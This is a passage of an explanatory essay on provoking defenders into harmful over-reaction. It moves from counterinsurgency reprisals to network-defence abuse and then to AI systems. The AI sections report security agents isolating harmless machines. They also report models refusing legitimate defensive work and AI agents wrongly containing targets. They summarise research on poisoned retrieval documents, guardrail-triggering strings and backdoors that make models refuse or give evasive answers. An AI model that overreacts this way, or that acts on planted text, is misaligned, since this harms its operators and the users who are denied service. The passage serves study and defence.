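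The researchers related demolitions to the number of suicide attackers who later came from each district, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for political events that affected all of them. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in punitive demolitions led to 11.7% fewer suicide attackers from an average district. An increase of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions led to 48.7% more. In the 2010 working-paper version, Benmelech and colleagues also reported that the deterrent effect of punitive demolitions faded with time and distance.

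This supports the advice to respond precisely, but only in a limited sense. A suicide attacker is already dead, so the people who lose the house are relatives, many of whom may have done nothing. Human rights groups have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that this makes the policy a war crime. Punitive demolition scores badly on Carter's measure of precision. It may have deterred attacks because people could see which act led to the punishment, and potential attackers cared about their families. Families whose houses were demolished because of their location could not have protected them by refraining from attacks.

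The data on precautionary demolitions cover only 2004 and 2005, and these demolitions took place mainly in Gaza, so the comparison partly reflects differences between places and periods. Benmelech and colleagues also acknowledge that demolitions may have increased other kinds of attack, which their figures don't include.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) examines civilian harm more directly, comparing insurgent violence across time and place after incidents that killed or injured civilians. According to a PRI news report on the research, *Afghanistan avoid civilian deaths both strategic and moral imperative* (2013), the data covered 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, and each incident led on average to six more clashes between insurgents and American or NATO forces.

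The increase in attacks came between six weeks and six months after the incident. If civilians had simply stopped passing on information, attacks should have risen at once. If news of the deaths had served as propaganda, violence should also have risen in areas far from the incident. Condra and colleagues found neither pattern, so recruitment and revenge are the likelier explanations.

Earlier work found no similar reaction in Iraq, but Shaver and Shapiro (2017) report that a 2012 study by Condra and Shapiro did. It found more insurgent violence after the American-led coalition caused civilian casualties, and less after insurgents caused them. Insurgents can evidently also lose support through their own carelessness.

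### Fewer attacks after shelling in Chechnya

Lyall tested for backfire in a war where most observers would expect to find it. Russian troops returned to Chechnya in October 1999, and by the following spring the war had become a guerrilla conflict, with disappearances, killings and suicide bombings. Between June 2000 and December 2005, artillery from two Russian bases hit populated places 159 times, killing at least 265 people and wounding 368.

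Much of the shelling was close to random. The base at Shali, which accounted for 71% of the shelling, practised "harassment and interdiction", firing at irregular intervals, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous. At the other base, Khankala, the main causes were drunkenness and accidents. One Russian commander described soldiers who would get drunk, fire a few shells, claim combat pay and get drunk again. A village's population, altitude and poverty barely helped predict whether the artillery would hit it.

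Lyall paired each shelled village with one that was not shelled but was similar in size, terrain, poverty and other characteristics. The pairs also had similar numbers of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps (house-to-house searches) in the previous 90 days. In the 90 days after a strike, attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The drop in shelled villages was larger by about half an attack per village, a reduction of 24%. Across all the strikes, this amounts to about 81 fewer attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136.

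Lyall found little evidence that the insurgents had moved next door. Attacks fell by about 7% in villages near the shelled ones and 6% in villages near the comparison ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also seems unlikely that anger took longer than 90 days to turn into violence, because when insurgents did attack again, their first attack usually came within two weeks, and the chance of a first attack then declined steadily.

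Lyall offers two explanations. Heavy shelling can drive out the people who feed and shelter insurgents. Even lighter shelling may turn villagers against the insurgents, because their presence seems to put everyone in danger. Villagers may then ask the fighters to stop, or may side with the government themselves. In that case, they blame the insurgents for the government's violence, which is the opposite of what a provoker wants.

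Lyall calls such shelling morally abhorrent and warns that 90 days is too short a period to draw conclusions about who wins a war. The study also cannot show whether a gentler policy would have worked better, since Russia did not try one. Still, the study is carefully designed, and anyone who claims that indiscriminate force always backfires would have to explain its results.

### Why the findings differ

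The studies may disagree partly because they covered different lengths of time. The reaction in Afghanistan could take up to six months, twice as long as Lyall's window. But in Vietnam, the estimated chance that a hamlet belonged to the more secure of two groups fell by 19 percentage points in the next quarter. A longer window might have reduced the effect found in Chechnya, but it probably would not have produced a result like Vietnam's.

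Researchers also measured different things, which may help explain why their results differ. Frightened villagers may launch fewer attacks while hating the government more. Lyall quotes a Viet Cong official from Dinh Tuong province, who said people there "hated the Americans a lot" but moved to government camps out of fear. Attack counts would miss that hatred, whereas tax collection and guerrilla recruitment might reveal it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because bombing in Vietnam increased attacks as well. Dell and Querubin also found no statistically significant effect of bombing on hamlet population growth, so the flight the official described was probably not typical of the later war.

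The strength of the insurgents seems a more promising explanation. An estimated 10,000 to 12,000 fighters resisted the Russian invasion of Chechnya at first, and by 2005 only 500 to 750 remained active. They were organised village by village and depended on local people. The Viet Cong were backed by North Vietnam and could use resentment to raise new units. Lyall expects groups without outside support to be the most sensitive to villagers' demands, but adds that insurgents may be weak because the state's violence has crippled them. With only a few wars to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of insurgents' strength from the effects of other differences between the wars.

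Provocation can backfire badly on a group that the state is able to destroy, as it did in Sri Lanka. In August 1989 the JVP, a Marxist movement that had been trying to overthrow the government, threatened to kill the families of soldiers who kept fighting it. A pro-government militia answered with death threats against the families of suspected JVP members, and the armed forces stepped up their campaign, wiping out much of the movement's leadership and membership by the end of the year. The severe response achieved its aim, whatever harm it did to the families. Pinczuk and Kurowski describe the JVP's threat as a fatal move by an increasingly desperate group in *Threshold of Violence*, a study for the US Army's special operations command.

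Chechnya also differs from the typical provocation because Shali's guns fired regardless of what the insurgents did, so no insurgent could have set them off on purpose. The Chechen results therefore help show whether indiscriminate force backfires, but are much less informative about whether a government should retaliate when someone is trying to provoke it. The study can't establish whether villagers who see militants draw fire onto their homes would blame the militants even more than the Chechens did, or be angrier at a government that deliberately chose their village.

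### Evidence that groups wanted the response

Documents occasionally show what a group hoped for. In the 1890s Armenian revolutionaries attacked officials and others connected with the Ottoman state. Carter quotes the historian Walter Laqueur, who wrote that the rebels could not hope to overthrow the government, so they relied on provoking savage Turkish retaliation, which they assumed would radicalise the Armenian population. The programme they drafted at Tiflis in 1892 included stimulating fighting and terrorising government officials. The quoted passage shows that they planned violence but doesn't mention reprisals, so the case for deliberate provocation rests largely on Laqueur's reading.

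Between 1894 and 1896, massacres killed at least tens of thousands of Armenians, and the Ottoman Empire remained in control. Those who ordered and committed the massacres are responsible for them, whatever the revolutionaries had hoped to achieve. If the revolutionaries did intend to provoke reprisals, they chose a state willing to be far more brutal than the "middling" level that Kydd and Walter consider necessary for provocation to work.

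Militants in post-war West Germany and Italy openly cited the state's readiness to use force as a reason for attacking its police, according to Carter. They had seen that such force could discredit a government. When West Berlin police killed the activist Benno Ohnesorg in 1967, the public outcry made more activists willing to consider violence.

In Vietnam, insurgents could have exploited the American rules of engagement, which allowed troops to attack a village without warning if any fire came from its vicinity. Dell and Querubin describe a leaflet warning villagers that they could expect "death from the sky" if the Viet Cong used their village to fire on troops and aircraft. Insurgents could also learn of the policy from such leaflets. A single guerrilla with a rifle could put a village at risk even if its people had refused to help the insurgency.

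Lyall notes that insurgents may stage attacks in areas they do not fully control so that the state punishes people who have withheld support. Lyall cites David Elliott's history of the Vietnam War, among other works, for this tactic. It is unknown how often insurgents used it, and the bombing estimates do not separate strikes that insurgents deliberately provoked from those they would rather have avoided.

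Carter has made the most systematic attempt to infer intentions from behaviour, using records of attacks by domestic groups in Western European democracies between 1950 and 2004. Carter classes attacks on soldiers or police as guerrilla attacks and all others as terrorism, and counts a response as forceful if the police, army or secret services took physical action in direct reply to a particular attack. About 1% of terrorist attacks drew a forceful response, compared with nearly 10% of guerrilla attacks.

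Carter then estimated how groups chose between the two tactics, given the response they could expect. Carter measured expected damage by the government's previous forceful response to the same tactic. Harm to civilians included arrests that did not lead to convictions, such as those of March 1978, when Italian police detained many people in response to attacks by the left-wing Red Brigades and then released them for lack of evidence. Groups tended to choose guerrilla attacks when the likely response would hurt civilians but do little damage to the group, and terrorist attacks when they had reason to avoid a forceful response. Carter concludes that groups used guerrilla attacks to provoke governments.

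The pattern fits Carter's argument, and a further test counts against the simpler explanation that police shoot back when the attackers are in front of them. But about nine in ten guerrilla attacks drew no forceful response, so they are an unreliable way to provoke one. The data also record what groups did but not why. A group might attack the police because it regards them as the enemy, and merely tolerate reprisals that fall mostly on other people. In the basic version of Carter's model, groups put up with retaliation they would be better off without.

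Blankenship's finding about weak administration rests on data from 1981 to 2011. In the same data, legal and political limits on the executive had no clear effect on repression. A provoker choosing a target might therefore learn more from a state's police records and tax offices than from its constitution. The results do not show whether provokers actually choose targets this way.

Governments also have their own reasons for responding heavily. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, told President Johnson that bombing in Vietnam would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would weaken the accusation that the administration "did not do all that we could have done". This resembles the penalty for restraint in Carter's appendix, and it could lead a government to overreact to an attack that nobody meant as bait. Researchers can detect backfire in attack counts and village records,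 but to prove baiting they need evidence of what the attackers expected beforehand. On current evidence, indiscriminate force often backfires, though not always, and the studies that show it backfiring do not establish that insurgents set out to provoke it.

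## Turning network defences against the people they protect

Wartime records rarely show whether an armed group wanted the reprisal it got. Computer security researchers can avoid this problem by setting off a defence themselves, usually against machines they own, and measuring what it does. They have studied three main methods: forging the victim's address so that the defence blocks the victim, setting off so many alarms that staff stop reading them, and misleading a system that writes its own filters into blocking normal traffic. The experiments show such attacks are feasible, but it is much less clear how often anyone uses them.

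### Forging the victim's address

Many defences block whatever address an attack appears to come from. But the sender of a message fills in the return address, and not every network checks that the address is genuine.

*Your Censor is My Censor* (Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of this weakness. It examines residual censorship, a feature of some national censorship systems. When someone requests a banned website, the system cuts the connection, then blocks even harmless traffic between that person's computer and the same server for a minute or more. An attacker can therefore cut a victim off from a server by sending it a forbidden request that appears to come from the victim's computer.

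Checking for a complete handshake, the short exchange in which each computer answers the other at the start of a traditional web connection, should prevent this. A forger can't normally complete the handshake, because the server's answer goes to the victim. But Bock and colleagues triggered residual censorship without a complete handshake in every such system they tested. The checks are lax because traffic between two computers often takes one route out of a country and another route back, so only half of the exchange may pass through a given filter. A filter that required the whole exchange would let some forbidden requests through.

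The researchers looked for residual censorship from computers in five countries and found it in China, Iran and Kazakhstan. In India they found ordinary censorship without the lingering block, and they could not trigger any censorship from their computer in Russia. They then used a machine in Seattle to attack 17 of their own computers around the world, repeating each attack 20 times.

| Country | How long a block lasted | Traffic needed to keep a victim from one service | Success rate in tests |
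|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60 to 180 seconds | As little as four packets every three minutes | 0% to 100%, depending on the victim, the server and the type of traffic |
| Iran | 60 to 180 seconds, occasionally about five minutes | About 730 packets a second (422 kilobits) | 100% against every victim |
| Kazakhstan | 120 seconds | About 1,090 packets a second (634 kilobits) | 100% with encrypted web requests; with unencrypted ones, 100% against half the victims and 0% against the rest |

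An attacker needs few packets, the small units in which data travels, to trigger China's filter against a victim because, for some kinds of traffic, it blocks everything from the victim's address to the service. The filters in Iran and Kazakhstan block only a single connection, identified partly by a number that the victim's computer picks from about 65,000. An attacker who doesn't know the number has to send packets for every possible one, which still takes less than a megabit per second.

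The perfect scores for Iran and Kazakhstan slightly overstate the attack's success, because the researchers gave the attacking machine the number in those tests. The traffic figures for the two countries are calculations of what a real attacker would need. Where attacks failed, it was probably because the forged traffic and the victim's traffic crossed the border at different points, and a block at one point did not apply at the other.

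In Iran and Kazakhstan, victims also prolong their own blocks, because each new packet they send restarts the timer and computers automatically resend messages that get no answer. The bombing scores in Vietnam had a similar feedback loop.

The attacker generally has to be on the same side of the filter as the victim, needs a network that lets out packets with forged source addresses, and gets no confirmation that the block has worked. Bock and colleagues knew of no use of the attack outside their tests when they published, though they thought it would be extremely hard to detect. They contacted several national computer emergency teams and never heard back. They doubt that governments will fix the problem, because a fix would cost money and might weaken the censorship. These governments also have little reason to care about the bystanders.

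The weakness reappeared when China began filtering QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, in April 2024. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, found that a single packet sets off a three-minute block. They rented a computer in each of 32 Amazon data-centre regions outside China and tried to cut them all off from a server in Guangzhou. The attack heavily affected 17, affected seven about half the time and had no effect on the other eight. They warn that the attack could also cut China off from the foreign servers that translate website names into addresses, causing widespread outages. In their conference slides, they report that they told China's emergency team in early 2025 and received no response. The filter later stopped reacting to traffic from abroad, but the attack still works from inside China.

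People have also tricked real defences by misrepresenting addresses. Bock and colleagues recount that in 2014 the developers of VPN Gate, a service for getting around censorship, noticed that China was automatically blocking every address on their published list of servers. They began mixing innocent addresses into the list. For two days they could choose which addresses the whole country blocked, until the censors started checking that each address belonged to a VPN server.

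Tor is a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays, many of them run by volunteers. *Defending the Tor network* (Gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, reports that from 20 October 2024 an attacker sent forged packets that made relays appear to be probing other people's networks. This triggered automated abuse complaints to the companies that hosted the relays. A few relays went offline temporarily, and some operators had to persuade their hosting company to restore a suspended account. Investigators traced the source and shut it down on 7 November. The attacker apparently hoped to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists.

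The attack on the network largely failed, since Tor's users noticed nothing, but it took up a good deal of the volunteers' time. The complaints were right that suspicious packets had arrived and wrong only about their source. A hosting company had no obvious way to detect this error from the complaint alone.

### Flooding the people who read alarms

Forging an address is most useful against a defence that acts automatically. For a long time, most intrusion detection systems only raised an alarm and left the response to staff. Coretez Giovanni wrote in *Fun with Packets*, which explains the design of an attack program named Stick, that automated responses were "rare due to self induced denial-of-service". So practitioners already knew that a system allowed to block traffic on its own could take down the network it was guarding. Leaving the response to staff reduced that danger but made the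 staff the next target.

Giovanni reasoned that organisations hire just enough staff to handle a normal load of alarms. A tool called Stick generated traffic to match a detector's published rules, using random return addresses. Within two seconds it produced more than 450 alarms and pushed the detector's processor to its limit. Staff might face a list of 60,000 apparent attacks with no quick way to find a real one.

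The attack worked for much the same reason as the one on national censors. To save time, detectors examined each packet by itself and did not check whether it belonged to a real connection. Giovanni found two products that did check, but they missed other kinds of attack.

Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise the flood of false alarms from Stick and develop countermeasures. They worried more about quieter uses of false alarms. They did not release their own tool, which could imitate nearly all the attack patterns that Snort, a widely used detector, checks for, and set off several hundred different alarms. They thought an attacker could use it to hide a real intrusion, frame someone else, discredit a detector's records as evidence, or distort systems that learn what is normal from past traffic.

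They also described a slower method, in which the attacker repeats some harmless activity until an administrator investigates it, decides it is a false alarm and filters it out. The attacker then uses the same activity in a real attack. This exploits a sensible habit, since administrators filter out known false alarms to keep their workload bearable.

Patton and colleagues showed they could produce the alarms but did not test how administrators would react. They also found it hard to tell whether anyone was already using the technique. Rusert's much later experiments on content detectors have the same gap.

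A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network, gets many false alarms even when attackers aren't trying to cause them. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites figures of over 17,000 alerts a week at a typical large organisation, more than half of them false. Stick would have produced 17,000 alerts in about 75 seconds. *CORTEX* (2025) illustrates the danger with the data breach at the American retailer Target, where security products raised alerts that got lost in the noise. If ordinary noise can hide an intruder, many intruders may see no need to add to it.

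AI may help here because software can read every alert without getting tired, but the benefit depends on its judgement. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that escalates harmless alerts to human analysts adds to their overload, while one that wrongly closes an alert may let a real attack continue unseen. A provoker who can find harmless activity that the agent reliably escalates could still flood the analysts with alerts.

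### Misleading a system that writes its own filters

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) could spread faster than people could write filters against them, so researchers built systems that wrote filters automatically. A typical system collected suspicious traffic, such as anything sent to decoy machines that had no legitimate visitors. It looked for a fragment that the samples shared, then blocked all traffic containing it.

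*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how an attacker can make a system that generates attack signatures automatically block legitimate traffic. The attacker sends traffic that looks suspicious but also contains a fragment found in normal requests. The system turns the fragment into a signature and blocks requests that contain it. If the fragment is the address of a shop's checkout page, for example, customers can no longer pay. Chung and Mok called this an "allergy attack" because the system reacts to something harmless. Others had discussed the idea in machine learning research, but Chung and Mok had not seen anyone demonstrate its effect on real intrusion detection or prevention systems.

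An allergy attack can do more damage than forging an address, because the bad filter it creates blocks everyone whose traffic matches it and may stay in place until somebody notices. Forging an address cuts off one victim at a time, and the attacker has to keep renewing the block.

The obvious precaution is to test each new filter on a stored sample of normal traffic and discard it if it would block too much. This would catch a crude attack, such as one aimed at a site's front page, but the sample can't include traffic that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a shop plans to open a sale on Friday at a new web address that an attacker can guess. On Thursday the sample contains no requests for that address, so a filter that blocks them passes the test and then shuts customers out when the sale opens.

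The test also needs some tolerance, because a sample of real traffic may contain a few attacks that nobody has noticed. Suppose the system accepts any filter that matches less than 1% of the sample. An attacker could induce it to write 40 filters, each matching a different 0.5% of normal requests. All 40 would pass, and together they would block 20% of normal requests. Even a single filter could do serious harm if it matched a page that few people visit but that is very important to them, such as the password reset page. A larger and more recent sample would help with rare pages, but it still could not include requests that nobody has made yet.

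Hand-written filters can have a similar weakness. Anti-virus programs often recognise a malicious file by a short pattern of bytes. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, developed a way to work out these patterns automatically and warn that a carelessly designed pattern can become "an instrument of attack". Someone who knows the pattern could plant it in a harmless file that the victim needs, so that the anti-virus software removes the file. The attacker doesn't have to corrupt the rule, because it is already too broad.

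### Automated response in company networks

Companies remained wary of automated responses long after Stick. In *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026) recall that five years earlier the security community met the idea with "strong hesitation", because such responses might disrupt the services they were meant to protect. They believe that AI-assisted attacks have since made automation urgent, but warn that any automated response can harm a business if it is wrong or someone abuses it.

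Security companies now sell AI agents for this work. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, cites a count of more than 50 start-ups doing so. Vendors of the products that *CORTEX* mentions advertise complete investigations and large gains in speed, but these claims don't mean the products have permission to act. In October 2026, *SecODD* reported that fully unattended cyber defence was not yet ordinary practice, although people and machines were increasingly working together within set limits.

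Research agents have considerable powers. The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) holds administrative passwords for its test network, and a language model chooses its responses. It can add firewall rules, stop programs, change credentials, cut machines off from the network and set up decoys. Much less public research covers which of these actions companies let agents take without approval.

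*SecODD* suggests a way to separate actions an agent may take alone from those that need human approval. In the lowest tier, the agent can only propose actions. In the next, it may act alone if staff can quickly reverse the action, as when it isolates a single machine. In the highest tier, actions such as revoking credentials or quarantining data need formal authorisation in advance, and two people must approve any that affect identity systems or customer-facing services. The tiers are a proposal, so they do not show what companies do now.

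An attack continues while an agent waits for approval. *BlueSTAR* (2026) notes that an agent acting earlier has weaker evidence and is more likely to disrupt legitimate work. The benefit of preventing an attack is invisible, so a deployer may see every mistaken shutdown but few of the successes, which makes it hard to judge whether the agent is too aggressive.

Even a simple automated response can be vulnerable to baiting. Gijsen and colleagues tested software that runs alongside a web application and restarts it when it detects signs of an intrusion. The restart removes anything the intruder has installed in the application's memory or temporary files. In 20 test runs, the software took three to four seconds on average to detect an attack, and a restart took nine to ten. After five restarts, however, the underlying platform began to delay further ones, a built-in precaution against programs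 that keep crashing.

Gijsen and colleagues did not expect this limit on the defence. It might also be useful to an attacker who doesn't want to break in and simply repeats the signs of an intrusion. Each restart would take the application out of service for about ten seconds, unless another copy could take over, and the later delays would keep it out for longer. The researchers did not test this kind of attack.

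Making the software less sensitive can cause it to miss attacks. It ignored repeats of the same attack sign for 60 seconds to stop its threat level from climbing without limit, so it missed a second, identical attack within that time. Gijsen and colleagues compare this trade-off to that of the human immune system, which can overreact with an allergy or underreact and let an infection spread. They doubt that one setting could suit every application and attack.

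### How AI responders behave in tests

A test that rewards an agent only for stopping intruders encourages the agent to shut down as much of the network as possible. Some researchers now also score agents on the disruption they cause. For example, *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes a simulator that deducts points whenever an agent isolates a machine.

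It also helps to compare agents with one that does nothing. During the experiments in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, the automated attacker was doing nothing, but the researchers assumed it performed badly because the defensive agents were blocking it. They discovered the mistake only because the idle defender scored so well.

Barnes measured wrong responses directly. Four AI models each handled 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker sends a deceptive email, steals a password, moves through the network and tries to take data. The models could read logs, alerts and emails, and could contain the attack by isolating machines, blocking web domains or resetting user accounts. Each incident lasted up to 15 steps. The fourth column of the table, calculated from Barnes's figures, covers only the incidents in which the model took some containment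 action.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of incidents where the model acted | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

All four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they often contained harmless targets along with it. They took roughly 43 wrong containment actions for every 100 correct ones, and looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, mainly because it acted less often. When it did act, it was about as likely as the others to contain something harmless.

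The set-up may have encouraged rash behaviour, because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use and every incident contained a real attack. The study did not compare the models with human analysts. Newer models have replaced these four, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Barnes also planted misleading text in the evidence, which makes the test relevant to baiting. A model failed this part if it used any tool on something named only in the planted text, so looking up an invented machine in the logs would count as a failure, as would trying to contain it. Crude instructions rarely worked, but text written to fit the situation succeeded in 15% to 25% of incidents, depending on the model. Because every scenario contained planted text, the results do not show how many of the wrong containments it caused.

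Most work on planted evidence examines attackers who want the agent to do too little. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested agents on logs and support tickets containing hidden text, which typically tried to make the agent play down an attack or leave out a clue. In 19% to 25% of cases, four models without a defence rated an incident's severity correctly on clean evidence but wrongly on doctored evidence. An attacker could presumably use the same channels to exaggerate a threat, though models might not be equally easy to push in that direction.

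Protection against one kind of manipulation can make the other easier. The defence proposed by Dai and Guerra-Manzanares reduced those errors to between 2% and 6%. One component automatically rates an incident as critical if the evidence contains certain signs that someone has misused a privileged account. This makes it harder to hide a real attack, but a provoker who knows the signs could plant them. A separate component, used when the agent recommends a response, blocks high-risk actions unless at least two sources support them, so the provoker would also have to fake a second source.

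None of these studies documents a real case in which someone deliberately baited an AI security agent into disrupting its owner's network. Barnes predicts that attackers will plant instructions "specifically to induce false-positive containment" but cites no incident. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its threat model that an attacker can insert false records into the data a defence relies on.

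The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this kind of attack has never happened. A company whose agent shut down a server because of planted evidence might well record the shutdown as an ordinary false alarm, especially if nobody checked where the evidence came from. The Tor attack was easier to recognise because it produced complaints at several hosting companies and the relay operators shared information with each other.

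## Making AI models refuse, block or report

In 2026, attackers in two hacking campaigns planted text about weapons in their malware, apparently hoping that an AI model scanning the code would refuse to read any further.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study for the security firm Cisco Talos, explains that a language model analysing a file receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together. If the model doesn't keep the two apart, it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Baiting can work even if the model doesn't obey the planted text, because a guardrail that classes the text as dangerous may also reject the harmless question that came with it.

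An attacker can trigger both a model's trained refusals and separate filters such as Llama Guard, a family of freely available models that label conversations as safe or unsafe.

### Short strings that block harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues set out the problem in 2025 as a new class of denial-of-service attack. In their set-up, software on the user's computer joins each request to a stored template, which might contain standing instructions about format, and sends the result to an AI service. The guardrail is a function f that gives 1 for an unsafe message and 0 for a safe one. If u is the user's request and t is the template, the attacker wants an altered template t* such that

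f(u + t) = 0 but f(u + t*) = 1

for every harmless request u. No attack quite achieves this, so the experiments measure the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Zhang and colleagues considered four versions:

- An attacker with a copy of the guardrail, including its internal parameters, adds text to the victim's template.
- An attacker without a copy does the same, but has to find text that works by sending messages and seeing which ones the system refuses.
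- An attacker slips examples of needless refusals into the data that a developer uses to fine-tune (further train) a model.
- An attacker uses such data to plant a backdoor, so that the model refuses whenever a certain innocent-looking phrase appears, and then adds the phrase to the victim's template.

Gaining access to the template is probably the hardest part of the attack. The attacker might exploit a security hole in the user's software, or publish a useful-looking template and wait for people to use it. Someone who can alter files on a victim's computer could also crash the program, but Zhang and colleagues argue that provoking refusals is stealthier.

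To find the text, a program starts with an openly dangerous request that the guardrail rejects. It then swaps and deletes words over many rounds, favouring shorter, less obviously dangerous versions that still cause rejections. This usually produces a short phrase that makes little sense to a human. The table shows how well such phrases worked when added to the end of a request.

| Target | What the attacker could use | Average length of planted text | Harmless requests blocked |
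|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | A copy of the guardrail, with English words only | 30 characters | 97.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Messages and replies | 12 characters | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Messages and replies | 14 characters | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Messages and replies | 16 characters | 15.5% |

The attack was far less effective against GPT-4o than against Llama Guard 3. Phrases tuned on Llama Guard 3 made its close relative Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of requests, but made GPT-4o block only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that meaningless text affects a model less if it reasons better, though they did not test this. The backdoor was also less effective against GPT-4o, which refused 12.5% of harmless requests after training on 20 doctored examples, compared with 77.8% for GPT-3.5.

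Newer guardrails can be easier to bait, however. Under the attack, Llama Guard 3 blocked about 20 percentage points more requests than the original version did. Zhang and colleagues blame developers for paying too little attention to false positives. They also tested two existing defences against jailbreaks. Both weakened the attack but left the guardrail catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests.

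### Documents that make a system refuse

An attacker without access to the victim's computer may still be able to add to the documents that a model consults. Many AI services answer questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the best matches to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the collection draws on a source that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia or a web forum, anyone can plant a document in it.

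Early attacks of this kind planted strings of odd characters, or instructions to do something forbidden. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that one of the cruder methods blocked 74.8% of general-knowledge questions on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, but only 5.6% on the much newer GPT-5.2.

Their own attack, TabooRAG, contains no instructions at all. The planted document describes circumstances in which answering would seem wrong. If the question asks who somebody is, for example, the document might be an invented court record that forbids anyone to disclose the name. A model trained to avoid helping people break the law then declines to answer. The attack has four steps:

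1. The attacker picks a question that users are likely to ask, and builds a private imitation of the target system around a stand-in model.
2. A language model writes a document that is relevant to the question and makes the answer look risky.
3. A program checks whether the document would rank among the top three search results and whether the stand-in model refuses to answer. If either check fails, the language model tries again.
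4. The attacker places the finished document in the real collection.

The attacker never has to probe the target, so a defender has no cluster of suspicious queries to notice. The process took an average of nine language model calls per document, compared with nearly 4,000 for an earlier method that repeatedly tested its documents on the target.

Li and colleagues tried the attack on nine models, using 200 questions from each of three public collections. With one planted document per question, GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The lowest figure for any model on any collection was 46.0%. A filter that looks for hidden instructions made little difference in most cases, because the planted documents contain none.

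The documents also worked on models other than the one used to write them. Those tuned on Llama 3 8B blocked 83.3% of general-knowledge questions on GPT-5.2, slightly more than the 77.6% they blocked on Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models separately but teach them to refuse in much the same cases, such as physical harm, social bias and breaches of legal rules. A document that makes one model refuse by presenting an answer as illegal is therefore likely to work on another. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the target uses, and one document could affect several services that search the same source.

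The experiments do not fully prove that shared safety training is responsible. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model either declined to answer or responded that it was unable to. Some of these responses may have occurred because the model accepted a false document as true, as a careful human librarian might if shown a court record marking a name as secret.

Defences had uneven results. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack's success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on one collection and had almost no effect on the other two. A fake-news detector helped on two collections but not on the third. Some filters made matters slightly worse, perhaps because they removed genuine documents and left the planted one in place.

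TabooRAG needs a separate document for each question, so the attacker has to guess what people will ask. A company that searches only its own vetted files is also much harder to attack this way. The tests used public collections of questions and did not involve any live service.

### Evasive answers in place of refusals

Refusals are easy to notice because a company can count them and investigate a sudden rise. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that avoids this detection. A planted document makes the model reply fluently without telling the user anything useful, which they call a soft failure. In their example, when a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the system discusses the song at some length, mentions conflicts between sources that don't exist, and never gives an answer.

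This attack exploits models' training to be cautious when evidence is unclear. The attacker plants a document that repeats the user's question, which helps the search find it, and then describes invented disputes or ambiguities. A second language model scores how useful the resulting answer is, and a program revises the document until the score falls within a target range between an outright refusal and a real answer.

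On three sets of 100 questions, 80% to 98% of replies were soft failures, depending on the model and the subject. Outright refusals never exceeded 15%. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues ran the replies through a standard test for refusals, which flagged almost none of them. Retrieving more documents didn't reduce the effect either. With one model, soft failures rose from 86% to 92% of replies when the number of retrieved documents went from four to ten.

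Most of these tests used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The attack is still worth taking seriously because users would probably blame a gap in the document collection rather than suspect sabotage. This suits a provoker who wants to make a service useless without prompting an investigation.

### Refusals that nobody provoked

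Provoking a refusal is easier if a model already refuses a lot of harmless work. This happens in computer security because defenders have to discuss the same techniques as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate.

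The refusal rate was 6.6% for Llama 3.3, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also depended on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, and none about reading logs. Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so the figures include some replies that were not outright rejections.

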